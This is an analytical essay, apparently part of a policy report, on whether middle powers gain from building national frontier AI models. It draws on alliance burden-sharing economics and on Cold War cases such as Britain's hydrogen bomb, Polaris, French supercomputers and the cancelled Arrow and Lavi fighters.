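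A drone strike on a data centre could disable the model running there whether it was American or French. A defence ministry can protect against this by keeping copies of the model and the data in several places, with enough spare hardware to take over. An open-weight or national model makes this easier, because the ministry can copy the weights wherever it likes. With a closed foreign model, it has to rely on whatever backup sites the supplier offers.

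### Would a national model make an armed force stronger?

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that money and organisation determine which states adopt a military innovation. He calls the two together a state's adoption capacity. Money matters more when each unit is expensive and the technology has no civilian buyers to share the cost. Organisation matters more when forces have to change how they recruit, train and fight. He expects these changes to be harder for organisations that are old, define their main task narrowly or rarely experiment.

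One of his cases is the aircraft carrier, which Britain pioneered during the First World War. Britain also had the money for carriers, but its admirals continued to see them mainly as support for battleships. It fell behind in using them as the American and Japanese navies learned to build fleets around carriers.

By Horowitz's measures, an existing language model is cheap to adopt, because civilian customers have paid for much of its development and a ministry can rent or download it, but the organisational demands are high. Officers have to share data between services that are protective of it, decide which recommendations a person must check, and train staff to notice when the system is wrong. In a 2018 article, Horowitz compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a single weapon, and expected uses that grow out of civilian technology to spread fairly quickly. If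 so, Ding's argument about economies also applies to armed forces, and using models well matters more than making one.

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli explain why even a rich state may fail to copy a rival's best weapons. Before the First World War, Germany needed only a few years to build ships comparable to HMS *Dreadnought*, Britain's revolutionary battleship. China spent far longer trying to match the American F-22 fighter and still struggled, particularly with engines, despite help from espionage. Stolen plans are not enough because a modern fighter has so many interacting parts that engineers discover many of the problems only by building and testing it, and solving them depends on the experience of large teams.

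Frontier models look like a partial exception to the Gillis' argument, since Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American leaders and anyone can download their models. Maven fits the argument better. American forces in the Middle East were feeding it data from 179 sources in 2024, and Palantir has spent years learning how its parts fail. European officials told Reuters that the continent has no equal to Palantir in scale and operational experience. Derk Boswijk, the Dutch arms procurement minister, said Europe has plenty of knowledge but it is "very fragmented". Palantir takes its language models from other companies, so it became hard to replace without building a frontier model.

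One weakness in the argument that organisation matters more than model quality is that a country with the best AI agents could overcome its integration problems faster than one without them. Agents already write a great deal of software, and they may soon do much of the slow work of connecting old military databases. But the country might need the best agents for only a year or two, because it would keep the finished software even after losing access to a rented model.

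Cyber operations are harder to prepare in advance, because attackers keep finding new flaws and the defender needs a current model each time. A middle power would gain most from its own frontier model in this area. The gain is limited to work that the national model could do and the best open-weight model could not, and it depends on having enough skilled people to act on what either model finds.

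## How do allies' capabilities combine, and what does one country's absence subtract?

A national frontier model would help a middle power's own cyber defenders, but most middle powers also depend on allies, who may gain little from it. If the United States has the best model and shares it, a weaker German or Japanese model hardly changes what the alliance can do. The weaker model matters more if the United States might stop sharing. Economists have studied how allies' efforts combine since the 1960s, mostly for armies and nuclear weapons, and much of their reasoning applies to AI.

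### Why large allies pay more

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) developed the basic theory in response to two complaints about NATO. The United States seemed to carry more than its share of the cost, and the alliance never raised as many divisions as its members said it needed. The theory explains both without assuming that any member was irresponsible.

They treated defence as a collective, or public, good. An alliance cannot easily deny protection to a member that pays nothing, and protecting one more member costs little. For example, if NATO could already defend Germany and France against a Soviet attack, defending Belgium too would cost almost nothing extra.

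Their illustration uses two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which pay the same price for defence but value it differently. Suppose that alone, Big Atlantis would buy 10 units and Little Atlantis would buy 4 (the numbers are invented). If they become allies and keep buying the same amounts, each is protected by 14 units, which is more than either thinks worth the price. Big Atlantis cuts back until the total is 10. Little Atlantis wants only 4, so it keeps cutting back until it buys none and Big Atlantis supplies all 10. In practice, a small country would probably spend part of its savings on extra defence, so it would contribute something, but less than its share.

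The total also falls short of what would be best for the allies together. Suppose an extra air-defence battery costs €100 million and is worth €60 million to one ally and €50 million to the other. They would gain €110 million between them, so they ought to buy it, but neither will do so alone. If b is an ally's benefit from one more unit and c is the cost of that unit, an ally acting alone keeps buying until

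b = c

The alliance as a whole does best if it continues until

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ = c

Olson and Zeckhauser's remedy is to divide the cost of each extra unit in proportion to the benefits. The two allies would then pay about €54.5 million and €45.5 million for the battery, and both would be better off.

A test of the theory on the 14 NATO members with armed forces in 1964 found a rank correlation of 0.49 between the size of a country's economy and the share it spent on defence, which is statistically significant but far from perfect. The United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence and Luxembourg spent 1.7%. The imbalance has lasted. Since about 1960 the United States has accounted for about 36% of the allies' combined GDP and more than 61% of their defence spending, according to the Cato Institute (2023).

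### When some benefits stay at home

Portugal was an exception in 1964, with the second-smallest economy in the group but the second-highest defence burden, at 7.7%. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, a national goal unrelated to NATO, although the extra troops may also have strengthened the alliance.

Later economists built this possibility into the joint-product model, in which the same spending produces some benefits for all allies and some only for the country that pays. *NATO's Approach to Multi-Domain Operations* (2023), which reviews this research, reports that the link between a member's size and its burden became insignificant in the later 1960s. By then NATO had moved from threatening massive nuclear retaliation to "flexible response", which also required conventional forces. American nuclear weapons could deter an attack on any member, but a Belgian tank brigade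 mainly protected Belgium, so Belgium had more reason to pay for it.

A national AI model is also a joint product. The country that builds it gets skilled jobs, tax revenue and some protection from a foreign supplier, regardless of what its allies get. France could therefore have good reasons to support Mistral even if no other NATO member used the company's models.

Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that allies that distrust one another may end up with larger forces, because each keeps some for its own purposes, but coordinate them less well. Distrust of Washington may have had a similar effect after the June 2026 restrictions, when it strengthened support in Europe for European models. If those models succeed, the allies will have more AI developers between them but will duplicate more work.

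### Sum, maximum and minimum

Adding up what each ally contributes is sometimes the wrong way to measure what they have together. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three ways of combining contributions, now usually called aggregation rules. If q₁ to qₙ are the allies' contributions and Q is the result they share, the rules are:

- summation: Q = q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ
- best shot: Q = max(q₁, q₂, …, qₙ)
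- weakest link: Q = min(q₁, q₂, …, qₙ)

Guarding a border with soldiers roughly follows the summation rule. Vaccine research is closer to best shot, because once one laboratory has an excellent vaccine, nobody needs the mediocre ones. A dyke around an island follows the weakest-link rule, because the sea comes in at the lowest point.

Hirshleifer showed that too little effort is a smaller problem under weakest link than under summation, and a larger one under best shot. In a weakest-link case, a landowner who neglects his stretch of a dyke floods his own fields, however high his neighbours build theirs. Under best shot, a country with a second-rate vaccine programme can close it and wait for someone else's vaccine. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer 1989) found that people behaved much as the theory predicts in laboratory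 experiments where players decided one after another.

It is harder to find out which rule a real alliance follows. Most research just adds up the members' spending. Conybeare, Murdoch and Sandler (1994), in *Alternative Collective-Goods Models of Military Alliances*, devised a statistical test to distinguish best shot from weakest link while allowing for private benefits. The two rules should produce different behaviour, because an ally under best shot cares mainly about what the strongest member is doing, while an ally under weakest link gains nothing by going far beyond the weakest. They applied the test to the Triple Alliance and the Triple Entente for 1880 to 1914, and to the Warsaw Pact and NATO for periods from the early 1960s to 1987.

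*The role of aggregation technologies in the provision of supranational public goods* found that best shot fitted NATO from 1955 to 1970 and summation fitted it from then until 2006. The change roughly coincides with flexible response, a strategy that made conventional forces more important. Later research found no return to best shot in the 1980s, when President Reagan's planned missile shield might have made American technology decisive again. The way allies' contributions combine can therefore change with the alliance's strategy, but a promising new technology does not necessarily change it.

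### Do smaller allies really free ride?

Free riding means benefiting from an ally's effort while contributing less than one's share. The 1964 correlation does not prove that free riding happened, because the United States had interests and bases around the world and might have spent more than Denmark even without allies to protect.

Plümper and Neumayer (2015), in *Free-riding in alliances*, tried to avoid this problem by studying changes in spending. For each of the smaller NATO members between 1956 and 1988, they estimated how strongly its military spending responded to growth in American spending, and to growth in Soviet spending when that was faster. They called a member a free rider if the two responses added up to less than 1. By this definition the vast majority were free riders, but the smallest members did no more free riding than the middle-sized ones. Distance from the enemy seemed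 to matter more. When Portugal was left out as an outlier, allies further from Moscow did more free riding, and those with a Warsaw Pact country on their border or just across the sea did less.

The broadest evidence comes from *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances* (Alley 2021), which examines 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007. Alley measured each member's share of its alliance's combined GDP and found little evidence that members with small shares held back their military spending. *Alliances and Collective Goods* (1987), a study of seven alliances from before 1945, also found burden sharing that public goods theory could not adequately explain. One reason it gave was that allies' armed forces cannot always substitute for one another.

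Plümper and Neumayer's results are compatible with Alley's, because neither study found that being small makes a country free ride. The studies differ on how common free riding is, but Plümper and Neumayer's covers NATO in the Cold War, while Alley's covers many kinds of alliance. *NATO's Approach to Multi-Domain Operations* reviews research that finds little free riding in NATO in the 1990s and more since 2014.

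Bargaining may explain part of this variation. E-International Relations' *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?* describes how the United States got West Germany to rearm, partly by threatening to withdraw troops. West Germany became one of NATO's highest spenders while hosting about 250,000 American soldiers. In the 1970s, Washington had much more success pressing South Korea than Japan to do more for its own defence, though Japan's economy was 25 times larger. South Korea had an enemy on its land border and was more afraid of facing it alone.

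Countries may also spend less on defence because cooperation gives them the same security for less money, which leaves their partners little reason to complain. *Free Riding, Network Effects, and Burden Sharing in Defense Cooperation Networks* found that countries with many bilateral defence agreements spend less, and that the data fit this explanation better than free riding. A middle power that trains no frontier model but uses its allies' models well could likewise argue that it is being efficient rather than free riding.

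### What would be missing if one ally stopped?

These studies cover armies and budgets, so applying the three rules to AI is an inference from how the technology works. Training frontier models seems to follow the best-shot rule, because three mediocre models do not add up to an excellent one, and allies can use the best model without training it again. *NATO's Approach to Multi-Domain Operations* treats space the same way, because satellites are expensive to launch but their information is easy to share.

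Allies' computing capacity for inference can roughly be added together, since a data centre in Norway can process requests that one in Texas has no capacity for. This works less well for training, because it is difficult to use chips in many distant places for a single training run.

The security of shared networks resembles a weakest-link problem, and the NATO study treats cyberspace the same way. If three allies keep the same secret plans on connected systems, a spy will try the ally with the worst defences.

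Suppose three allies contribute 100, 5 and 3 units to each of these activities, and the second ally stops building models. The units are invented and mean something different in each row.

| What the allies share | Rule | Before | After the second ally stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | Summation | 108 | 103 |
| Best available model | Best shot | 100 | 100 |
| Network security, if imported tools keep the second ally at 5 | Weakest link | 3 | 3 |
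| Network security, if the second ally falls to 1 | Weakest link | 3 | 1 |

If the second ally stops training frontier models and also gives up its data centres, the allies' combined computing capacity falls by less than 5%. If it stops training but keeps its chips for inference, the total does not fall, and could rise if it spends the savings on more chips. The allies' best model is unaffected. Network security weakens only if the second ally drops below the third, which depends on whether it can still get good tools from abroad and has people who can use them.

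Small contributions can matter if many countries make them. Plümper and Neumayer calculate that NATO's smaller members provided about 32% of its military spending between 1955 and 1988, though none of them provided more than 7.4%. If each had withheld its share because it seemed unimportant, the alliance would have lost almost a third of its spending. Allies could lose data-centre capacity in the same way, but the argument hardly applies to models, because many small models are no substitute for the best one.

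The second ally might also have overtaken the leader. If the leader has a 90% chance of producing a breakthrough and the second ally has an independent 2% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 90.2%. The extra 0.2 percentage points may be worthwhile if the breakthrough would be enormously valuable, but they are a weak reason to fund a national laboratory. The case is stronger if the second laboratory pursues an idea that the leader is neglecting.

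The table assumes that the leader always shares its model. Olson and Zeckhauser thought small allies had an advantage in bargaining, because a large country that threatened to stop contributing would hurt itself most. That still applies to building AI, since nobody would believe an American threat to abandon frontier models unless Germany paid more. But Washington can keep building the models while stopping foreigners from using them, as it did in June 2026, so its threat to exclude an ally is much more believable than a threat to disarm.

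Some benefits are hard to withhold from other countries. Olson and Zeckhauser (1967) point out in *Collective Goods, Comparative Advantage, and Alliance Efficiency* that a country that weakens an enemy helps everyone else who has that enemy, with or without a treaty. If American agencies used AI to break up a hostile hacking group, Japan would be safer whether or not it had access to the model. But Anton Leicht told 80,000 Hours that, by default, most countries without their own frontier models will take on all the risks of AI while getting few of the benefits.

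### When is a weaker second supplier worth having?

If the leader withholds its model, the allies have to use the best one they can still get. In the example, that means a drop from 100 to 5, but these numbers measure effort, so they exaggerate the loss in usefulness. A developer with far fewer chips can still make a useful model, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Open-weight models are therefore the real competition for a second supplier. A country that loses the leading model can run Kimi at home, so it benefits from a second supplier only to the extent that the supplier is better than Kimi. A rough estimate of the benefit is:

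yearly value of a second supplier = d × (1 − e) × (S − W)

Here d is the share of the year the country expects to be without the leader's models, and e is the chance that the second supplier is unavailable at the same time. S is the value to the country of a year's use of the second supplier's model, and W is the value of a year's use of the best open-weight model. If W is larger than S, the second supplier is worth nothing as insurance.

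Suppose a year with the second supplier's model is worth €80 billion and e is 20%. All the amounts are invented.

| Share of the year without the leader (d) | Value of open-weight models (W) | Yearly value of the second supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | €70 billion | €0.4 billion |
| 20% | €70 billion | €1.6 billion |
| 5% | €30 billion | €2 billion |
| 20% | €30 billion | €8 billion |

If keeping the second supplier going costs €1 billion a year in public money, it is worth paying for in every row except the top one. With good open-weight models, the country would break even if it expected to be without the leader for about 46 days a year. If open-weight models became much worse, nine days would be enough. The June restrictions lasted about 18 days, so even a repeat every year would not justify the expense while good open-weight models were available. The case for a second supplier depends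 at least as much on whether China keeps publishing weights as on what Washington does.

The two suppliers are most likely to fail together if the second is also American, because one new rule could cover both. Mistral is subject to French and European law, but it buys its chips from Nvidia. If the United States banned chip sales, Mistral could probably keep serving customers for some time on its existing chips while its next models were delayed. Cohere will be subject to Canadian and German law if it completes its merger with Aleph Alpha. Fortune (2026) also mentions Sakana AI, a Tokyo company working on domestic AI infrastructure for Japan.

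A second AI supplier helps little in a short emergency if the customer has never used it, because switching takes time. ASML has agreed to use Mistral's AI in its products and research, so it would be able to switch faster if it lost access to an American model. A government could prepare in the same way by giving a second supplier some routine work every year.

The formula leaves out the chance that a second supplier also reduces d, since Washington has less to gain by threatening to cut off an ally that it knows has an alternative. If the leader's models are worth €100 billion a year and the second supplier reduces d from 5% to 4%, its value in the top row rises from €0.4 billion to about €0.6 billion. This extra benefit would disappear if Washington withheld a model for fear of misuse.

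Several allies could share the cost. If four countries in the position of the top row each paid €250 million, each would get €400 million of insurance. But each would do better if the other three paid for everything, and Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments suggest that the temptation to let others pay is greatest with best-shot goods. The country where the developer is based has the most reason to pay, since it also gets the jobs and the legal control. Its partners may then worry about depending on it, as Berlin worries about depending on a French rival to Palantir.

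### Making allied systems work together

Allies do not get the full benefit of their separate contributions unless their systems work together. *NATO's Approach to Multi-Domain Operations* uses a "weaker-link" rule for forces that depend on one another, such as satellites that find targets and artillery that fires at them. Every contribution counts under this rule, but improving a weak one helps most. The harmonic mean behaves in this way:

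Q = n ÷ (1/q₁ + 1/q₂ + … + 1/qₙ)

With contributions of 100, 5 and 3, Q is about 5.5. Doubling the leader's contribution to 200 raises Q only to 5.6, but raising the third ally's from 3 to 4 raises it to 6.5. If AI-assisted operations work like this, the United States would gain more from an ally whose data its software can read than from another improvement to its own model. The NATO study predicts that one member's build-up will encourage others to build up too, because satellites are more useful when a partner has the artillery to act on what they find.

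A separate national model could make cooperation harder. If a French system and an American one describe the same target differently, staff have to translate between them during a battle. Common data standards would reduce this problem and let each country change its model without rebuilding everything around it. A single shared model would be simpler, but one undiscovered flaw could then affect the whole alliance, and one government could switch the model off for all the others.

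### Would allies rather have something else?

A country that spends money on a national model has less for contributions that its allies may need more. In the example with allies at 100, 5 and 3, if the second ally moved one unit of spending from training to the third ally's network security, the best model would stay at 100 and the security of the shared network would rise from 3 to 4. A German government that wants to be a more valuable ally might therefore do better to send cyber defenders to a smaller neighbour than to train a model that the United States will not use.

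This is an argument for specialisation, which NATO has promoted before under the name Smart Defense. In *The Economics of Smart Defense*, Hartley says the aim is to spend better without spending more, with each ally concentrating on what it does best. He also warns against "magic wand" economics, in which governments announce their intentions and expect efficiency to follow. A country that gives up building models to specialise in cyber defence must actually pay for that specialty and trust its allies to supply what it has given up. That trust has been harder for European governments since June 2026.

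Washington may not want its allies to have frontier models. E-International Relations explains that allies who can defend themselves need the alliance less, so a leading power is often reluctant to ask for more from those who could contribute most. It may let an ally spend little on defense in return for military bases, a good trade agreement or a promise not to build nuclear weapons. By the same logic, the United States might prefer that Japan buy American AI rather than build a competing model. In that case, Japan would not lose standing in Washington by not developing a frontier model, but it might have to give up something else in exchange for access to American ones.

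### A US-led allied project

An ally could also help build the leading model in return for the right to use it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together at highly secure sites. They would begin with a pilot project, gradually invest more if it went well, later bring in the remaining frontier projects, and only then seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or even decades to build.

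He argues that a joint project could be safer, more legitimate and harder to misuse than one run by a technology company or a single state. It would also suit a best-shot technology, because the allies would put their money into one strong attempt rather than several weak ones. If they divided the costs in proportion to the benefits, as Olson and Zeckhauser recommend, they would have less reason to free ride. Access to advanced chips would be another incentive to join.

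A share in the project would not protect an ally from losing access if every copy of the model were in the United States. Lutnick's June 2026 letter applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, so a British engineer who had worked on a joint model might also lose access to it. A treaty could require copies of the weights in several member countries, but each copy would be another target for thieves, who would need to breach only the least secure site. Members would have to accept a higher risk of theft to reduce the risk of losing access.

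The United States would also need a reason to agree. According to Brookings, five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, largely on AI infrastructure, so a few billion from each ally would add little. Allies might be more persuasive if they offered electricity or scarce parts of the chip supply chain. Belfield's plan also assumes that progress will continue to depend heavily on computing power. He says the case for the plan would be much weaker if better algorithms let developers use less computing power.

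A looser arrangement would be easier to start. Leicht and three colleagues describe how Washington could run a programme to export American AI to its allies. Allies in such a programme might negotiate better guarantees than they have now, but they would still be customers. Kennedy, Botting and Kucik (2026) report in *The Sovereignty Trap and Other Lessons* that American officials and allied diplomats met in Washington on 4 June 2026, eight days before Lutnick's letter, to discuss how to build allied AI without fragmentation or dependency.

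Middle powers could instead build a model together without the United States. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes such a partnership and cites the European physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. In the insurance formula, a US-led project would mainly reduce the risk of losing access to the leader's model, while a project without the United States would create a better second supplier.

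Leicht warns in *The Moonshot* that advocates of such a project have not explained how it would survive American pressure and voter opposition at the same time. guywj replies in *The Future's Not Set* that setting the requirements so high could become an argument for doing nothing. Leicht's concern about American pressure is serious because Washington could offer one or two members excellent terms for American models if they left, and the remaining members would have to pay more for a weaker coalition.

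## What happened to countries that gave up earlier strategic technologies?

The United States has long pressured allies that build their own strategic technology. During the Cold War it refused to sell France advanced computers, threatened to stop protecting West Germany, and persuaded Israel to drop a fighter aircraft. It also gave Britain nuclear secrets after Britain showed it could build a hydrogen bomb. Most of the allies that gave up a programme kept their alliance and got a usable replacement, sometimes a better one than they could have built. They usually had to accept conditions, and the best terms went to countries that had something the United States wanted.

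### Britain's hydrogen bomb

British scientists helped develop the first atomic bombs in the United States, but in 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which banned sharing nuclear secrets with other countries. Britain carried on alone and tested an atomic bomb in October 1952. Two years later its government decided to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. RUSI's *A Very British Nuclear Conspiracy*, which draws on archival records, says that ministers wanted prestige, savings on conventional forces and renewed nuclear cooperation with the United States.

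The first test, on 15 May 1957, fell short of one megaton. Early reports put the explosion at 0.5 megatons, equal to half a million tonnes of TNT, and the minister responsible told the press that it was "in the megaton range". By 20 May the government knew that the true figure was closer to 0.3 megatons. The minister advised against correcting the statement, and the government withheld the real figure until 1993. A second test on 19 June, meant to correct flaws in the design, produced an even smaller explosion. Britain did not test a weapon that clearly exceeded one megaton until November.

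*Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff*, published in the London Review of Books, argues that none of Britain's four Pacific tests in 1957 was a hydrogen bomb test in the modern sense. If so, Britain might have gained access to American secrets by pretending to have a hydrogen bomb. The historian John Baylis disagreed. According to The Independent, he pointed out that American experts had attended the tests, estimated the yields themselves and been impressed by British progress. Even if the inflated claim could fool newspaper readers, it probably could not fool the people who advised Washington on whether to share its secrets.

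In July 1958 the US Congress (1958) changed the law to let the president transfer parts and nuclear material for atomic weapons, but only to a nation that had made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". The Federation of American Scientists (1958), which feared that sharing would help more countries acquire the bomb, reported that the Senate debate had made clear that only Britain qualified. The United States and Britain signed a Mutual Defence Agreement the day after the president approved the law.

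Access therefore legally required demonstrated capability, but it is less clear that the tests persuaded Congress to change the law. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 shocked Americans and made them keener to pool research with allies. President Eisenhower already thought the McMahon Act had been a mistake. Britain was also providing intelligence, as well as bases for American missiles. Congress may have first decided to help Britain and then written a condition that Britain met.

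After earning access, Britain stopped relying on its own designs and adopted an American hydrogen bomb, the Mark 28, with changes to meet British safety rules. The agreement is still in force, and the White House (2024) described an amendment to make all its provisions indefinite. But cooperation could shrink without anyone breaking the agreement. Frank Panton, a British official who had worked on nuclear liaison in Washington, recalled that the United States authorised no new areas of exchange between 1965 and about 1971, and that discussions stopped or stayed within areas already authorised.

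### Blue Streak, Skybolt and Polaris

Britain also needed a way to deliver its bombs. In the 1950s it began developing Blue Streak, a ballistic missile designed for launch from underground silos. The missile took several minutes to fuel, so a Soviet attack might have destroyed it on the ground, and its estimated cost kept rising. Harold Macmillan's government cancelled it as a weapon in April 1960, after spending roughly £60 million.

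Macmillan planned to buy Skybolt as a replacement. Eisenhower had agreed to sell him the missile, which British bombers could carry and the United States was paying to develop. Macmillan separately agreed to let American submarines use a base in Scotland. But in late 1962 President Kennedy's administration cancelled Skybolt after failed tests and rising costs. Britain no longer had a missile of its own to fall back on, although the administration had not meant to disarm it.

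The two leaders met at Nassau in the Bahamas that December, and Kennedy agreed to sell Britain submarine-launched Polaris missiles. Britain built the submarines and warheads, and paid the price of the missiles plus 5% towards their development. It had to assign the submarines to NATO, but could use them independently if its "supreme national interests" were at stake. The political scientist Richard Neustadt, whom Kennedy asked to investigate the crisis, found that each government had waited for the other to propose a way out.

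This was a very good deal. Polaris was much harder to destroy than either Blue Streak or Skybolt, it served from 1968 to 1996, and developing something similar would have cost Britain far more. It helped Macmillan at Nassau that he could remind Kennedy of Eisenhower's promise, that the Americans were using the Scottish base, and that Britain could make its own warheads. A country with none of these advantages might not have been offered a replacement.

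Relying on American missiles limited what Britain could offer other countries. Time's *The Allies After Nassau* recounts that French President de Gaulle suggested that Britain share its advanced missile technology. When Macmillan replied that he would have to discuss it with Kennedy, de Gaulle told him that France could do nothing to ease Britain's entry into the European Common Market. De Gaulle vetoed British membership in January 1963. He had other reasons, including farm policy, but the episode confirmed his view that Britain was too close to the United States.

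### France and the computers it could not buy

France tested its first atomic bomb in February 1960. In August 1963 Kennedy said that he recognised France as a nuclear power under American law, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. France therefore seemed to meet the condition under which Britain had received American help, but Kennedy also required France's integration into NATO, which de Gaulle was trying to loosen, according to *Les supercalculateurs* (Mounier-Kuhn, 2013). De Gaulle had already turned down the Polaris missiles that Kennedy offered after Nassau. In *A Further Nuclear Offer to General De Gaulle*, Ball (1963), Kennedy's under-secretary of state, advised that de Gaulle would accept help only without political conditions, and that giving it that way would harm American interests in Europe.

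The dispute then spread to computers. France's Atomic Energy Commission wanted a powerful new American machine, such as Control Data's CDC 6600, which its military division could have used to design a hydrogen bomb. Washington refused an export licence in May 1965. A compromise in October 1966 allowed only the commission's civilian side to buy American supercomputers. The civilian side received a CDC 6600 a year later and a large IBM machine in 1968.

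France also launched the Plan Calcul in 1966 to create a national computer industry. People often describe it as a response to the American embargo, but an American company's takeover of Bull, France's leading computer maker, also mattered. The new national company, CII, concentrated on mid-sized business computers. Mounier-Kuhn describes the plans for a large computer as very vague, so the programme was never likely to supply the kind of machine that the United States had refused to export.

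*Plan Calcul* (2022), a study based on the programme's archives, found that the French government had hoped to create an ordinary commercial industry but ended up as the programme's funder, entrepreneur and customer. French organisations kept buying from abroad. By 1969 France had 148 large computers, more than any other European country, and Control Data alone had supplied 32 machines. In the mid-1970s the government merged CII with a company partly owned by the American firm Honeywell.

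The nuclear programme did much better. The American refusals may have slowed it, but France still tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1968. The nuclear force was less independent than de Gaulle claimed, though. Its first bombers relied on American tanker aircraft to refuel in the air, and some historians think the force could not reliably have survived a Soviet attack until it had three missile submarines in 1974.

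The United States eventually changed its policy, and in February 1970 President Nixon decided to help France with its missiles, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*. He and his adviser Henry Kissinger thought a stronger French force would improve the American position against the Soviet Union. French officials said the help saved them time and money.

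When France asked the United States for much more nuclear help in 1973, Kissinger planned to give it only "tid-bits" to keep it interested. He also hoped that nuclear rivalry between France and Britain would "keep Europe from developing their unity as a bloc against us". France had shown that it could build nuclear weapons, but it still had to deal with a supplier that used small favours to influence it.

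In 1976 the military side of France's Atomic Energy Commission was trying to buy the more powerful CDC 7600. It had ordered the machine after encouragement from Washington, but officials in several American agencies were reluctant to grant the licence, according to a document published by the Office of the Historian. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, Kissinger argued that the French programme was now too advanced for a refusal to achieve much. He recommended approving the sale but telling France only after satisfactory talks with its president, and hoped that France would in return help to tighten controls on civil nuclear exports.

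### West Germany, Sweden and the bomb

West Germany wanted nuclear weapons, or at least the option of having them, although it had promised in 1954 not to make any. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, a study of West German policy from 1954 to 1969, Gerzhoy disputes the usual explanation for its restraint, that American protection made a German bomb unnecessary. Gerzhoy argues that an ally in a dangerous place may want both an alliance and a bomb, because it can never be sure that its protector will stay. To keep the ally from building a bomb, the protector has to threaten to leave if it does and promise to stay if it does not. The threat works best on an ally that depends heavily on the protector's forces.

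West Germany had hundreds of thousands of American troops on its territory and a Soviet army across its border. Gerzhoy finds that American threats and assurances together made it back down from seeking nuclear weapons. It also gained a permanent seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, where the United States began to consult allies about nuclear strategy, and in 1969 it signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. France needed American troops less and could defy the United States.

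Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, praises Gerzhoy's account but doubts that it explains what counts as enough assurance. When the Johnson administration dropped a plan for a shared allied nuclear force, West German interest in the bomb revived, even though American troops remained. Miller also asks why allies start nuclear programmes if they can expect threats. They may hope to keep the work secret or to trade it for a stronger commitment. He suggests that West Germany may not have expected such pressure, because the United States had no reputation for enforcing non-proliferation until the 1970s.

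A middle power that tried to build a frontier AI model could face the same pressure. If Washington came to see such models as dangerous weapons, an ally that built one might weaken its American security guarantee, and the most dependent allies would find it hardest to continue. There is little sign of this so far. American firms want to sell AI to allies, and the June 2026 restrictions limited access to two American models but did not require anyone to stop building their own.

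Sweden, which had no formal alliance to lose, began nuclear weapons research in 1945. Its military leaders later wanted about 100 small weapons to use against an invading Soviet army. The original plan relied on Swedish uranium and reactors that could also make plutonium for bombs. The historian Thomas Jonter has shown that the United States made this plan less attractive by offering cheap enriched uranium for civilian reactors, on condition that Sweden used it only for peaceful purposes.

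American policy only partly explains why Sweden gave up the bomb. The governing Social Democrats were divided over it and kept postponing a decision. Military leaders became less enthusiastic when they realised that nuclear weapons would take money from aircraft and ships. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and became a leading advocate of disarmament.

Sweden gave up the bomb but kept developing other advanced technology. The Swedish company ASEA designed its own civilian reactors, and Saab kept building fighters. Even these had foreign parts, and in 1978 the United States blocked the sale of Saab's Viggen to India because its engine used American technology. Sweden probably lost little by giving up the bomb, partly because American planners had secretly decided by 1960 that the United States should be ready to help it against a Soviet attack. A neutral country further from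 NATO could not have expected such help.

### Two cancelled aircraft

In the 1950s the Canadian company Avro developed the Arrow, a supersonic fighter designed to intercept Soviet bombers over the Arctic. It flew well, but it was expensive, no foreign government ordered it, and long-range missiles were making bombers seem less important. Prime Minister John Diefenbaker cancelled it on 20 February 1959. Avro dismissed about 14,000 people that day. Around thirty of its engineers later joined NASA, where several played important roles in the programme that put people on the Moon.

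Instead of building the Arrow, Canada bought used American Voodoo fighters and Bomarc anti-aircraft missiles. The Bomarcs needed nuclear warheads that the United States would control, and Diefenbaker could not decide whether to accept them. In January 1963 the US State Department publicly contradicted his account of the negotiations. His government lost a confidence vote within a week and then lost the election, and his successor accepted the warheads. Diefenbaker had other political troubles, but buying American weapons had forced Canada to make a decision it might have avoided by building the Arrow.

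Canadian industry did benefit from the Defense Production Sharing arrangement, under which the United States let Canadian firms compete for its military contracts on nearly the same terms as American ones. The two governments also aimed to keep their arms trade roughly in balance. Canada gave up designing complete combat aircraft but did well in parts, engines and smaller civilian planes. This gave it jobs and exports, but very little influence over which weapons the United States chose to build.

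Israel depended on the United States to pay for most of its Lavi fighter. Pentagon officials thought the aircraft would cost far more than Israel claimed and would compete with American fighters. Dov Zakheim, who led the Pentagon's review and later wrote *Flight of the Lavi* (1996), argued that Israel could get more for its money by buying American aircraft. The Israeli cabinet cancelled the Lavi in August 1987 by 12 votes to 11, eight months after its first flight.

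In return, the United States agreed to sell Israel more F-16s and to let it spend up to $400 million a year of American military aid domestically. Israel Aircraft Industries dismissed thousands of workers, but much of the Lavi's electronics work carried over to other projects. Israeli firms improved imported fighters with their own radar and electronics, built drones, and developed an anti-missile system with American money. Israel launched its first satellite in September 1988.

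It is hard to say how much the Lavi's cancellation added to Israel's technology boom in the 1990s. Some of the aircraft's engineers founded or joined successful companies, and people often credit them with the boom. But hundreds of thousands of immigrants, many with technical training, arrived from the former Soviet Union at the same time, and the government began subsidising venture capital. Israel still needed American approval for some of its most important exports, and in 2000 Washington pressed it to cancel the sale of an airborne radar system to China.

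### Why Europe built Galileo

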